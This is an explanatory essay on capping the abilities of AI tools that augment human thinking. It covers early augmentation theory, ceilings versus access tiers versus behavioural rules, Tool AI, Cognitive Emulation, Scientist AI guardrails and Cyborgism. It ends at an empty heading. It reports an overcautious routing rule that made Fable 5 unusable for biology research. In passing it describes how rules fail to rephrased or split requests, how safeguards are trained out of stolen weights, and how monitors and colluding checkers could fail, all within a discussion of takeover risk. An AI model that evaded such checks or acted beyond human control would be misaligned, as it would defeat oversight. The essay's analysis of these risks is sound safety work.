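# Capability limits for AI tools that augment human thinking

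## What augmentation tools are, and what a limit on them would limit

Intelligence augmentation is the use of technology to extend what a person can think through or solve, while the person still directs the work. Writing and the slide rule are old examples. Since the 1950s the idea has mostly concerned computers, and in recent years artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers and campaigners now want AI companies to build systems for this purpose and keep them under a capability ceiling, a stated level of ability that a system may not exceed, whoever uses it. The ceiling has a separate history from computer-based augmentation, whose founders were trying to get more out of machines.

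### From the intelligence amplifier to the augmented architect

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) began by comparing intelligence to muscle power. A workman with a thousand horsepower at his command supplies about a tenth of one horsepower himself, and an amplifier of the same ratio for thinking would give its user an IQ of a million. To show that people of ordinary intelligence could build one, Ashby reduced intelligence to selection. Random processes produce right answers all the time, mixed in with wrong ones. A child who doodles for long enough will write a correct equation among many wrong ones, and a mathematician is someone who discards the wrong ones.

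Ashby argued that selection can work in two stages, and that the second can be much larger than the first. Someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit choice. The secretary who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a choice of 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000). In Ashby's machine, the person makes the small choice by specifying the result, such as a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. The machine makes the larger choice by trying one arrangement after another and rejecting each that fails the conditions. The Homeostat, a small device of this kind, searched a random collection of about 300,000 settings for one that held four needles steady.

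Ashby calculated that a blind search for the best next two moves in a chess position, trying a million combinations a second, would take nearly a billion billion years. The second half of the paper therefore deals with shortcuts. The most powerful is to settle a problem one component at a time, which, for a thousand components with a hundred options each, cuts the number of trials from 100<sup>1000</sup> to 100,000. Even with these shortcuts, the person only states what is wanted, and the machine finds solutions that its designer could not have found.

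J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, gave the person more to do. In 1957 he kept a log of his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours making six sets of measurements comparable, then saw what they showed in a few seconds. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) divides the work accordingly. People set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare cases the program has no routine for. The computer turns hypotheses into models, tests them against data, runs simulations and plots the graphs. It may also attempt diagnosis and pattern recognition, but there it has "a clearly secondary status".

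Licklider expected this partnership to be temporary. People would supply the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede the distant future of thinking to machines alone. He thought the interim would last perhaps 15 years, though it "may be 10 or 500", and would be the most creative period in intellectual history.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, studied the person and the equipment as one system. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as well as they need to, and solve it, even if it had seemed insoluble. He gave the example of an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The architect proposes the shapes and judges each view, while the computer redraws the building, keeps the lists and calculates,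 for example, that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier", then accepted it in the sense that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained human being, language, tools and methods. He also demonstrated the opposite effect by tying a pencil to a brick, which made writing slower, less precise and more tiring. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), a shortened version of the work, describes what he called the executive capability, which plans, selects and supervises all the smaller steps in a task. When someone writes a memo, this capability draws on habit, strategy and intuition.

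The three differ most on this executive part. Ashby gave it to the machine once the person had set the goal, Licklider divided it between person and machine, and Engelbart's architect keeps nearly all of it. This difference is now described in terms of autonomy, the extent to which a system chooses and carries out steps without a person deciding each one.

### How a present-day assistant works

Today's assistants are built on neural networks, which are programs made of layers of connected units. Developers set the strengths of these connections, called weights or parameters, by training the network on examples rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this process in stages. Developers first collect and filter a huge amount of data. In pre-training, they run the data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips,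 which produces a model with broad general knowledge. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as one that verifies the answer to a mathematics problem. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

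A model by itself only turns an input into an output. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it memory, tools and repeated attempts. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. People direct the product through prompts, which are instructions in ordinary language. With a suitable scaffold, a model can also run as an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own actions. The same model can therefore answer a single question for one customer and work through a week of tasks for another.

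A model's apparent ability also depends on elicitation, the effort made to get its best performance. Better prompts, a better scaffold, or more computing time for each answer can all help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the progress since January 2025 to post-training and extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from larger models and more data. A model's ability when pre-training ends is therefore a poor guide to what people will later be able to do with it.

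Who can alter a model depends on how its developer releases it. A closed-weight model stays on the company's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Others can still copy some of a closed model's ability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

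As of December 2026, the strongest models can complete long technical projects with little help. In testing before their November release, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, compared with 17.9% for the previous version.

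### Three things people call a limit

Public argument about "limiting AI" often does not distinguish between a ceiling on ability, a restriction on who may use an ability, and a rule about behaviour. A biologist who studies how viruses attach to human cells might want an AI research assistant. Most of the work, such as reading papers, cleaning data and checking statistics, is harmless. Some of it is dual-use, because knowing what makes a virus attach more firmly is useful both for designing a treatment and for making a more dangerous virus. Society might decide to limit the dual-use part.

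Under a capability ceiling, the assistant cannot do the dual-use work for anyone, including the biologist, the company's own engineers and a thief who copies the weights. The ceiling concerns what the system can do at its best, so it has to hold under strong elicitation, and a poor result from a casual prompt is weak evidence that it does. For this part of the research, the biologist loses the tool's uplift (the difference between what a person achieves with it and without it) when the danger is removed.

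A restriction on access leaves a model's ability in place but limits who can use it. For example, a biologist applies to the company, a reviewer checks the laboratory, and the company grants an access tier, which determines the abilities a user may use. A student with an ordinary account gets a lower tier. Anthropic does this with a single underlying model, which it offers to everybody as Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards, and to approved organisations as Mythos 5.2.

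Rules about behaviour govern how the assistant uses an ability it has, for a user who already has access. The developer might train it to explain published findings on viruses but not to design anything, or to wait for the biologist's approval before each experiment. A rule can also redirect a request to another model. In August 2026, Fable 5 was still passing questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

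A capability ceiling, an access tier and a behavioural rule can look identical to the biologist using the assistant, because in each case the biologist gets no answer. They differ when circumstances change. If someone steals the weights, the access tiers are gone and the thief can start training the behaviour away, but an ability the model never had is still missing. If a user finds a clever rephrasing, or splits a forbidden request into innocent-looking steps, the behavioural rule may fail, but the ceiling and the access tier still apply. If the biologist turns out to be trustworthy, a company can relax a tier or a rule in an afternoon, but it would have to build a more capable assistant to lift a true ceiling.

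### Four places where a limit can sit

Each kind of limit also needs a physical or legal point at which somebody applies it. For the biologist's assistant there are four.

Training is the earliest stage at which a developer can limit a tool, because the model doesn't yet have the ability being limited. Before pre-training begins, the developer can carefully filter the data to remove dangerous knowledge, such as papers on making viruses more dangerous. The developer could also train a smaller model, or train it for less time, but the resulting assistant would be weaker at everything.

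A limit can also be applied to the finished model. The developer takes a network that has already learned some virology and changes its weights, either to make it withhold that knowledge or to erase it. The change is copied along with the model, which is an advantage over limits that run on a company's server. But anyone who has the weights can train them further. The change counts as a ceiling only if the erased knowledge stays erased after that training. Otherwise it is only a rule about behaviour.

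The third place is access, which covers everything between the user and the model: accounts, identity checks, filters that block certain inputs and outputs, and monitoring of what users ask. The biologist's request passes through all of these before an answer returns. These controls can be precise enough to target a single laboratory and a single topic, but they work only as long as users must go through them to reach the model. An open-weight assistant running on the laboratory's own computer may have none of them.

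The last of the four limits is on computing hardware. Training and running a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a computation, and FLOP per second measures its speed. A government could cap the total FLOP that a company may use to train the assistant, or the speed at which a data centre may run it. The biologist would never notice the rule directly. This limit is the bluntest of the four because a count of operations doesn't show whether they were used for virology or translation. Its advantage is that chips are physical objects, which inspectors can find and count.

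Developers can place limits in more than one place. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a November update on risk management, describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage. These layers can combine different kinds of limit. The biologist's assistant might have gaps in its training data, withhold certain designs and require users to fill in a verification form. It would still have no ceiling in the strict sense if a determined expert could draw out the missing ability.

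### The reasons for wanting a ceiling

People who want to limit what an AI system can do, and not only who uses it or how it behaves, give three reasons. One is the loss of human control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The campaign Keep the Future Human sees the danger in systems that are highly intelligent, highly autonomous and highly general, meaning able to do a wide range of tasks. It holds that unchecked development of such systems will almost inevitably end with the replacement of human beings. It favours "Tool AI", which stays under human control because it lacks at least one of the three properties. On this reasoning, restricting access would not remove the danger, because a system that can outmanoeuvre the people in charge of it is dangerous even when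 the user is a well-meaning biologist.

Another reason for a limit is that a capable system can help people who mean harm. A novice who could not make a biological weapon alone might be able to make one with an assistant that supplies expert laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule this out. Some people favor a ceiling because they doubt that anyone can reliably tell biologists from impostors or keep a valuable model's weights from leaking, and neither would be necessary if no model could give this kind of help.

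The remaining reason for a limit is speed. AI systems can do part of the research that produces better AI systems, which can then do a larger part, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. Those who fear it argue that progress could outpace society's ability to absorb it, because legislators, courts and safety testers work at a human pace. Gathering evidence about a new system's effects already takes so long that developers release its successor in the meantime. The concern now appears in coverage of ordinary product launches. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) noted that the November release was the company's first since METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, assessed how far AI is accelerating AI research at Anthropic. A ceiling adopted for this reason would have to cover skill at AI research in particular, because an assistant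 that is safe in the biologist's laboratory could still help engineers train the model that replaces it.

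## The case for tools that are bounded by design

Some supporters of a ceiling believe that people would give up little by accepting one. In their view, AI becomes dangerous when one system combines several properties, so engineers can leave one out and still build very useful machines. The limit is then part of the tool's design, so nobody has to hold back a finished model that could do more.

### Three properties, and tools that lack one

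Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, set out this view in *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. Several large companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people often define loosely as "human-level AI". Aguirre objected that this definition leaves open which humans and which abilities, and that existing systems were already superhuman at some things. He defined AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks, which corresponds to capability in this report), each at or above the level of the most able humans. He argued that people can do their jobs because they combine all three, so a machine that also combined them could replace people wholesale.

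In Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *AI* (2025), Aguirre explained why he worries most about autonomy. A language model that only answers questions returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. Because the model needs the person's instructions to continue, it works at their speed and they can correct it. An autonomous system could run at 50 times human speed, or as 50 copies in parallel, and nobody could follow what it did. Aguirre imagined an obedient, well-meaning worker, a thousand times faster than its employer, designing a fusion reactor. Asking whether the reactor should produce 10 gigawatts or 100 would mean waiting so long that the worker would probably decide for itself, which would weaken the employer's control.

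The table classifies some systems under this scheme, based on Aguirre's examples in the essay and the interview. AlphaGo is the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go.

| System | Capability | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | Moderate | Low | High |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
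| AlphaGo | High | Low | Low |
| Passive question-answerer ("oracle") | High | High | Low |
| Human-level personal assistant | Moderate | High | Low to moderate |
| AGI | High | High | High |

Systems in every row above the last can count as Tool AI, but they are not equally safe. Aguirre wrote in *Engineering the future*, the Keep The Future Human chapter on what to build in place of AGI, that systems with two of the properties are more widely useful and more dangerous, and would take major efforts to manage. He compared AGI to a pet tiger and a tool to a chainsaw, which can still take off a leg. He also admitted that pushing one property very hard tends to raise the others.

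Aguirre wants developers to start with a problem and build only as much AI as it needs. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he complained that a person who wants help with a calendar now also gets expertise in nuclear physics and virology. His favourite example of a narrower tool is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had failed to solve for decades. According to the Keep The Future Human chapter, it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model of 2023. A developer could also build something in between by devoting half of a computing budget to general training and half to one field, which might produce a system with superhuman ability in that field and nearly human general knowledge.

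AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow tool can be both cheap and superhuman, but protein folding suited it unusually well because researchers could score each prediction against a known structure. Aguirre acknowledged that a program that wrote only poetry would be hard to build without general ability, and that driving, which looks narrow, takes extensive knowledge of the world to do safely. The claim that people can have nearly everything they want from tools is therefore most convincing in fields with a clear measure of success.

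### A number, and a reason to believe it

A tool also has to stay under control, and in the Keep The Future Human chapter Aguirre asked for much more than developers now provide. Aguirre argued that people should be closely involved in what the system is doing and should keep the important decisions for themselves, and that developers should guarantee limits on anything the system does by itself. Such a guarantee would consist of a probability for some event and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other dangerous industries already calculate figures such as the average time between failures, and defend them in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

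Suppose a company sells an assistant that can read its owner's email but must never spend money without permission, and promises that the chance of a forbidden payment is below one in a million per task. To support that promise by testing alone, the company would need about three million clean trials, because by a standard statistical rule, *n* independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Those trials would also have to resemble real use, including use by people trying to trick the assistant.

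Aguirre therefore put his hopes in formal verification, in which engineers state a property mathematically and prove that a program has it for every possible input. Engineers can do this now for short programs and simple properties, such as an off-switch that always works. He expected AI to write proofs about much longer programs, perhaps including AI systems themselves. Progress since then, including the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, supports the proof-writing part of this forecast. Stating the right property is a separate difficulty. An engineer can specify that the payment program rejects any request without the owner's signature, but it's much harder to specify mathematically that the assistant will not talk its owner into signing something foolish.

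Even if owners could control a tool perfectly, some could use it to do harm. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to break the law. A capable, obedient tool would remove that obstacle. Aguirre thought improved versions of current safeguards might be enough to prevent this if companies managed access responsibly. He also wanted strong restrictions on the release of powerful open-weight models.

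### Cognitive Emulation

In February 2023, two years before Aguirre's essay, the London start-up Conjecture proposed a way to build such tools. *Cognitive Emulation* describes systems that would reach their answers by the same kinds of steps as a person. For example, they would play chess well for the same reasons that a good human player does. Conjecture wanted to reproduce human reasoning rather than simulate neurons, and either a neural network or ordinary code could carry out each step.

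To build a bounded tool, engineers would first reduce what Conjecture called "Magic", meaning computation that works although nobody knows why. Most of a modern AI model is Magic. Some would have to remain, but the engineers would record where it was and why they needed it, much as Rust programmers have to label any code that lacks the usual memory protections.

Once engineers understood the parts, they could predict the system's abilities and keep them within a human range. Current methods don't allow this. Users were still finding new abilities in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, long after its release. A system in the human range should also fail in human ways, which matters because laws, audits and management practices all assume workers with roughly human abilities. Conjecture proposed that a design succeeds if the emulations can replace the people any organisation relies on without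 drastically changing how the organisation behaves. The emulations would take on whatever task a user gave them, as a paid employee does, but without an employee's emotions and desires.

If a biologist asks an ordinary assistant to review the research on a virus, it returns a finished review. A cognitive emulation would search, extract the findings, compare the methods and draft the text as separate steps, and the biologist could read and change the procedure between them. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) adds that the company would avoid ever-larger models, autonomous agents and swarms of agents, and would keep a human in the loop. According to the paper, if this worked, the main danger would shift from a system with the wrong goals to a person with bad intentions.

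Conjecture acknowledged that its approach was slower and that a malicious or negligent user could still do terrible damage. It compared its approach to Deep Blue, a chess computer that took engineers a great deal of specialised work to build, and the current approach to AlphaZero, which taught itself and plays far better. If, as this comparison suggests, understandable systems are usually weaker, companies will need some reason other than performance to build them.

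For a time Conjecture thought it had found one in reliability. In *2 Years*, Connor Leahy (2024), the company's chief executive, announced that Conjecture, by then about 20 people, was "all in" on Cognitive Emulation and had its first business customers. He said that its systems broke tasks into small building blocks, performed each with "perfect accuracy" and combined them into harder tasks. Such a system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but it would carry out ten simple instructions in order every time. The announcement included no test results to support this.

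By December the company was calling its work "cognitive software". Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, argued that AI had broken a useful link between understanding and ability. An engineer who builds a faster aeroplane usually understands aeroplanes better than before, but an AI company can make a more capable model by adding data and chips without understanding it any better. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing, and left to become US director of ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability (ControlAI, *Superintelligent AI*). The strongest claims for Cognitive Emulation remain untested in public, though the company's closure doesn't refute the idea.

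In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built a program that has no neural network and whose every reasoning step people can read. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural program that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The leading commercial models score far higher on the same test, which suggests that readable reasoning is possible and very cheap but still much less capable.

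### Services and scientists

Aguirre credited the idea of modular, understandable AI partly to Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that advanced AI could be a collection of services, each performing a defined task with limited time and resources, rather than a single mind with plans of its own. For a bridge design, one service might propose structures, a second check the loads and a third estimate the costs, while an engineer chose between the results. Drexler called the full collection "Comprehensive AI Services". Because it would include a service for developing new services, it could eventually cover any task people wanted done.

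Drexler's approach limits each AI service's task and resources, but not its ability. A service that designs bridges could be far better than any human engineer. AI services as a whole could also improve quickly, because Drexler expected them to automate AI research. These limits may reassure people who want a ceiling on ability because they fear a takeover by a single scheming machine. They offer much less reassurance to people who fear that AI will advance faster than society can adapt.

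Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, would also leave intelligence uncapped. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world and almost no means of acting on it. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Today's chatbots imitate human writing, but a Scientist AI would treat a human statement as an observation to explain, so it would not conclude that a drug is safe just because someone wrote that it is.

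Its answers would be probabilities that take account of every plausible theory:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

For example, suppose the data give a 70% chance to a theory on which a drug harms 1% of patients, and a 30% chance to another on which it harms 20%. The system would put the risk at 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20%, or 6.7%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report 1%. This caution matters when the Scientist AI serves as a guardrail on other AI, one of the uses its designers intended. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeded a set threshold. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the design, including this use. Nobody can list every theory that might explain the world, so the system has to approximate the sum, and the approximation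 may leave out the theory on which the action is dangerous.

### Whether bounded parts make a bounded whole

All of these designs join limited parts into a whole that can be far more capable than any of them. A single logic gate in a computer chip does almost nothing, but enough gates of one simple kind can make any digital computer. Ashby's intelligence amplifier relied on the same effect. In Aguirre's Keep The Future Human chapter, none of the opaque components comes close to AGI, but the composite is "both highly general and highly capable". Such a system is Tool AI only because people control it.

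Small failure rates add up when a job has many steps. If each step works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, a ten-step job succeeds 99% of the time, but a thousand-step job succeeds only 37% of the time. To finish the longer job 99% of the time, each step could fail at most about once in 100,000 attempts. That is why Leahy's claim of perfect accuracy was so important to Conjecture's plan. Failures may also not be independent. If a dozen modules use the same underlying model, one misleading document could cause errors in all of them. A composite can also go wrong even when every part does its job, for example if one module shortens a report by dropping a caveat and the next treats the summary as settled fact.

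Human oversight is limited by time. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Aguirre for Clearer Thinking, imagined an AI system with access to its owner's email and bank account that took 20,000 actions while its owner slept. At 30 seconds per action, the owner would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to check one night's work. The owner can slow the system down or check only a sample. Limiting each part of a system to human-level ability does not help, because many human-level workers operating at high speed can do things that no person could. Conjecture's swap test has the same weakness, because an organisation of 100,000 obedient human experts would pass it but could still be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands.

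Supporters of composite systems reply that these systems should be compared with a single large model of equal ability. People can read what modules send each other, provided that developers require plain language even where another format would be more efficient. Engineers can also remove a module or use one to check another. Drexler argued that designers can keep such checkers from colluding by giving them different information and tasks.

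These advantages are real, and a composite system can also have firm limits on what it is permitted to do. If only one module has a connection to the bank, and engineers have proved that it rejects unsigned payments, then no other module can use that connection to make an unsigned payment, however capable it is. Joining parts can preserve limits on permission like this one, but it generally does not preserve limits on ability. A composite system may therefore be a well-controlled tool and still exceed a capability ceiling that each of its parts would meet.

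### Where human level lies now

Aguirre criticised "human-level" as a definition but still relied on it, since the tools he would allow include general systems "at human but not superhuman level". He also wrote in the Keep The Future Human chapter that tools are probably manageable as long as they stay comparable in power to the most advanced systems of the time (March 2025).

AI systems have since moved well past that point, but unevenly. The models that solved open problems in black hole physics still fail most freelance projects, so they outperform experts in some fields and do worse than an ordinary freelancer in others. Today's leading models already exceed the ceiling if it applies to a system's best skill. A ceiling on the average across all skills would allow a model far better than any human at designing viruses, as long as it was bad enough at something else.

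Conjecture proposed looking at how a system reasons as well as how well it scores. A program that reached its results through steps an expert could follow would be in the human range even if it worked faster than the expert. This is a sensible standard for medicine or law, where someone has to judge the reasoning. It fits mathematics less well, since a computer can check a formal proof no matter how strange the process that found it.

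Aguirre's scheme avoids contradiction differently, by allowing tools to exceed experts and ruling out only the combination of high capability, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold does what no biologist could, but it remains a tool because it is narrow. The scheme leaves little room for today's leading models, which are already general and highly capable and so can count as tools only if they lack autonomy. In July 2025 Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that autonomy was the property developers had not yet solved in general systems. They have since gone a long way towards solving it. For such a model to qualify as a tool again, its developer would have to restrict how it acts, which depends largely on the scaffold around it, or go back to a weaker or narrower model.

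### What waiting would cost

An argument about timing supports these designs, even if tools turn out to be much less useful than AGI. Keep The Future Human argues that almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits of more powerful systems if people wait until they can build them safely, but that there may be nobody left to enjoy them if people rush and get it wrong. Aguirre accepted that cures for diseases would take longer, and called this "a real cost". He left open the possibility of building more powerful AI later, but wanted humanity as a whole to make that decision deliberately.

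The word "almost" allows for the people who would die in the meantime. Roughly 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligent AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, and that the risk it poses is human extinction. If we count only people alive today, a year's delay is then worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by roughly 7.5 points. Anyone who also counts future generations, or doubts that AI would end most deaths so quickly, will accept a longer wait for a smaller reduction.

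The argument is strong for people who think the danger is large and that time would reduce it. But delay would make AI safer only if researchers used the time to develop the guarantees that Aguirre asked for and competitors waited too. A country that stopped alone would accept the disadvantages of delay and might face the same danger from AI built elsewhere. Aguirre answered that a race between the United States and China would decide only which of them superintelligence "gets first", so neither would gain by winning. That gives a government reason to stop only if it shares his belief that nobody could control what it was about to build.

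## The case for keeping the human as the only source of goals

Some researchers would limit a machine's agency but not its knowledge or fluency. They think a system could know more than any biologist and still be a tool, as long as a person decides where each line of thought goes. *Cyborgism* (2023), an essay about using language models for alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), gives the fullest account of this position. Staff at Conjecture helped develop the idea and Connor Leahy coined its name, but it takes the opposite approach to Cognitive Emulation, because it would leave the opaque model as it is and train the person to handle it.

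The essay was partly a response to OpenAI's alignment plan, in which AI research assistants would do more and more of the work while people mostly supervised.

### Predicting text and pursuing a goal

A base model, which is a language model straight after pre-training, has learned only to predict text. Given the words "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every possible next word. A program draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Cyborgism* calls such a model a simulator. It continues whatever text it is given, whether a physics lecture or a quarrel, and has no preference about how the text ends.

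An agent pursues a goal, so it tends to recover from interference. If someone blocks one route, it tries another. A simulator does not recover, and changing a single word can send its text in a completely different direction. The essay compares prompting a simulator to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The ball obeys strict laws, but its path becomes harder to predict the further it rolls.

The distinction applies to the model as a whole. A base model continuing a story about a swindler will write the swindler's plans. One reader of the essay asked how to interpret simulated characters that do seem to pursue goals.

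### Gaps for the person to fill

Base models made poor research assistants in 2023. They predicted how a document would continue, and a correct answer is only one of many ways a document can continue after a question. They lost coherence in long texts, partly because each mistake became part of the text they predicted from, which made further mistakes more likely. They could not determine the current date unless someone supplied it, and the quality of their writing varied greatly.

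AI companies treated these as faults and trained them away. The essay argued that the faults were missing abilities that a dangerous autonomous agent would need, so repairing them would bring that agent closer. Researchers would gain little, because by the time a repaired model was really useful, a dangerous one would be nearly ready too. Repair also narrowed what a model could do. ChatGPT answered as one cautious character, while its base model could write as almost anyone and would accept any premise.

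*Cyborgism* therefore relies on the person for what the model lacks, since the person already has goals, remembers the argument and knows the date. Some of the model's faults then become useful. A model with no memory of last month's failed attempts can approach a problem afresh. Erratic quality matters less when someone discards the failures. If each output has an independent 1 in 20 chance of being good, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one good output. The person still has to recognise it, which takes time and expertise.

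This reasoning counts against the passive question-answerer, or "oracle", which Aguirre classed as a tool. To answer hard questions well, an oracle must stick to the question, break it into parts, follow a long chain of reasoning and know the present state of the world. An agent needs the same abilities. The essay does not settle whether an oracle would be safe to use. Its objection is that building one teaches developers most of what they need to build an agent. Aguirre's scheme classifies a finished system by how it acts, so it does not account for what developers learn by building it.

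### Steering with Loom

The essay uses "cyborg" to mean a person and a model thinking together while only the person's preferences direct the process. Human approval of the result is not enough to meet this definition. A manager who signs off a finished report controls whether anyone uses it, but not the earlier choices that shaped it. An agent's goals affect a process through many small influences, none of them powerful alone, and the essay argues that all of these should come from the person. Its example of a suitable tool is Loom, an interface built by Janus, the researcher who wrote the essay's appendix. Loom displays text as a tree, with each branch showing a different continuation.

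Suppose a researcher wants to know why an AI system that passed its safety tests might still cause harm. The researcher types "The tests missed the problem because", and Loom shows three continuations. In the first, the tests were too short. In the second, every test request was polite, so nobody saw how the system handled rude ones. The third turns into a short story in which the engineer in charge had fallen in love.

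The researcher prunes the love story, saves the first branch for later and opens the second, then adds "The same was true of" to the end and asks for three more continuations. One contains a point the researcher had not considered, that every test was in English. That branch is useful for two paragraphs before it drifts into the history of translation, so the researcher returns to the last good sentence and generates again. By now the researcher has written about a dozen words, but has made every decision about which direction the text should take.

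Janus worked this way with GPT-3, usually choosing a new branch at least once a paragraph. Janus typically chose from fewer than five continuations, but sometimes from as many as 100. The largest tree was about 10,000 pages long.

By Ashby's measure of selection, the person supplies very little of the text. Choosing one of eight continuations supplies three bits. A 60-word paragraph contains roughly 300 bits, at about one bit per letter, so the person contributes around 1% of it. According to the essay, that can be enough to steer the text, because the person's bits all push in one direction, unlike the model's. Twenty such choices supply 60 bits, which can single out one path among about a billion billion.

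The argument fails if the model's output leans consistently in some direction. When all eight continuations share an assumption, choosing between them cannot remove it, so the user has to notice it and write something else. One reader of *Cyborgism* objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control of the cyborg they have joined. Another, who liked the proposal, thought it was false to say unconditionally that "the human is doing the steering". The essay concedes part of this, listing a formal account of agency among the work still to be done and warning that researchers could unknowingly build a system in which the human is not the source of agency.

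Speed is another weakness. Under Amdahl's law, if a machine speeds up a share *p* of a job by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If the human's reading and choosing take 40% of the time, even an instantaneous model makes the work only 2.5 times as fast. A reader who raised this limit, known as Amdahl's law, doubted that the method would speed up research by even 50%. Better interfaces could shorten the human part, which is why the proposal calls for more tools like Loom and more researchers trained to use them.

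The evidence for the method was thin, and by the essay's own account much of it was anecdotal. After about six months of intensive use, Janus reported that GPT-3 had been too weak to be "massively directly helpful" for alignment research. The main benefit was a better understanding of how such models behave. Janus had written about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to work through a problem in steps) in 2020, two years before it became widely known.

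### Interfaces that change how the user thinks

Loom gives its user more material to think with. Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, went further and aimed to change the operations people think with. They contrasted "cognitive outsourcing", in which someone hands a problem to a computer and receives an answer, with tools whose operations become part of the user's own thinking. People already think in words, maps and algebra, all of which somebody had to invent. An experienced Photoshop user can think of applying the clone stamp to a layer, a thought nobody could have had before the program existed.

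Their main example was a tool for designing fonts. A picture of a letter 64 pixels wide and 64 high takes 4,096 numbers to describe. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts learned to produce such pictures from only 40 numbers. To make a "bolder" control, the program averages the 40 numbers for some bold fonts, does the same for some ordinary fonts, and subtracts:

new font = old font + *a* × (average of bold fonts − average of ordinary fonts)

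The user changes *a* with a slider. Users can also create controls by dragging five to ten examples into each of two boxes, such as fonts with serifs and fonts without. When the network made a capital A bolder, it moved the crossbar down, which kept open the hole at the top that thicker lines alone would have filled. Professional designers do the same, but nobody had programmed that rule. A beginner who plays with the slider can see the rule applied and may start to use it deliberately.

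The model has no goals here, and the user decides what to explore, so the tool fits the cyborg ideal closely. But a model without goals can still influence its user. Carter and Nielsen described face models in which a control for adding a smile also made the face look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training pictures were smiling. They noted that developers can often correct a bias they know about, but had no way to be sure of finding every one. The font tool had more obvious defects, such as leaving the tail off a capital Q. Their essay contains no test of whether users learned to think differently.

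### Tools for public reasoning

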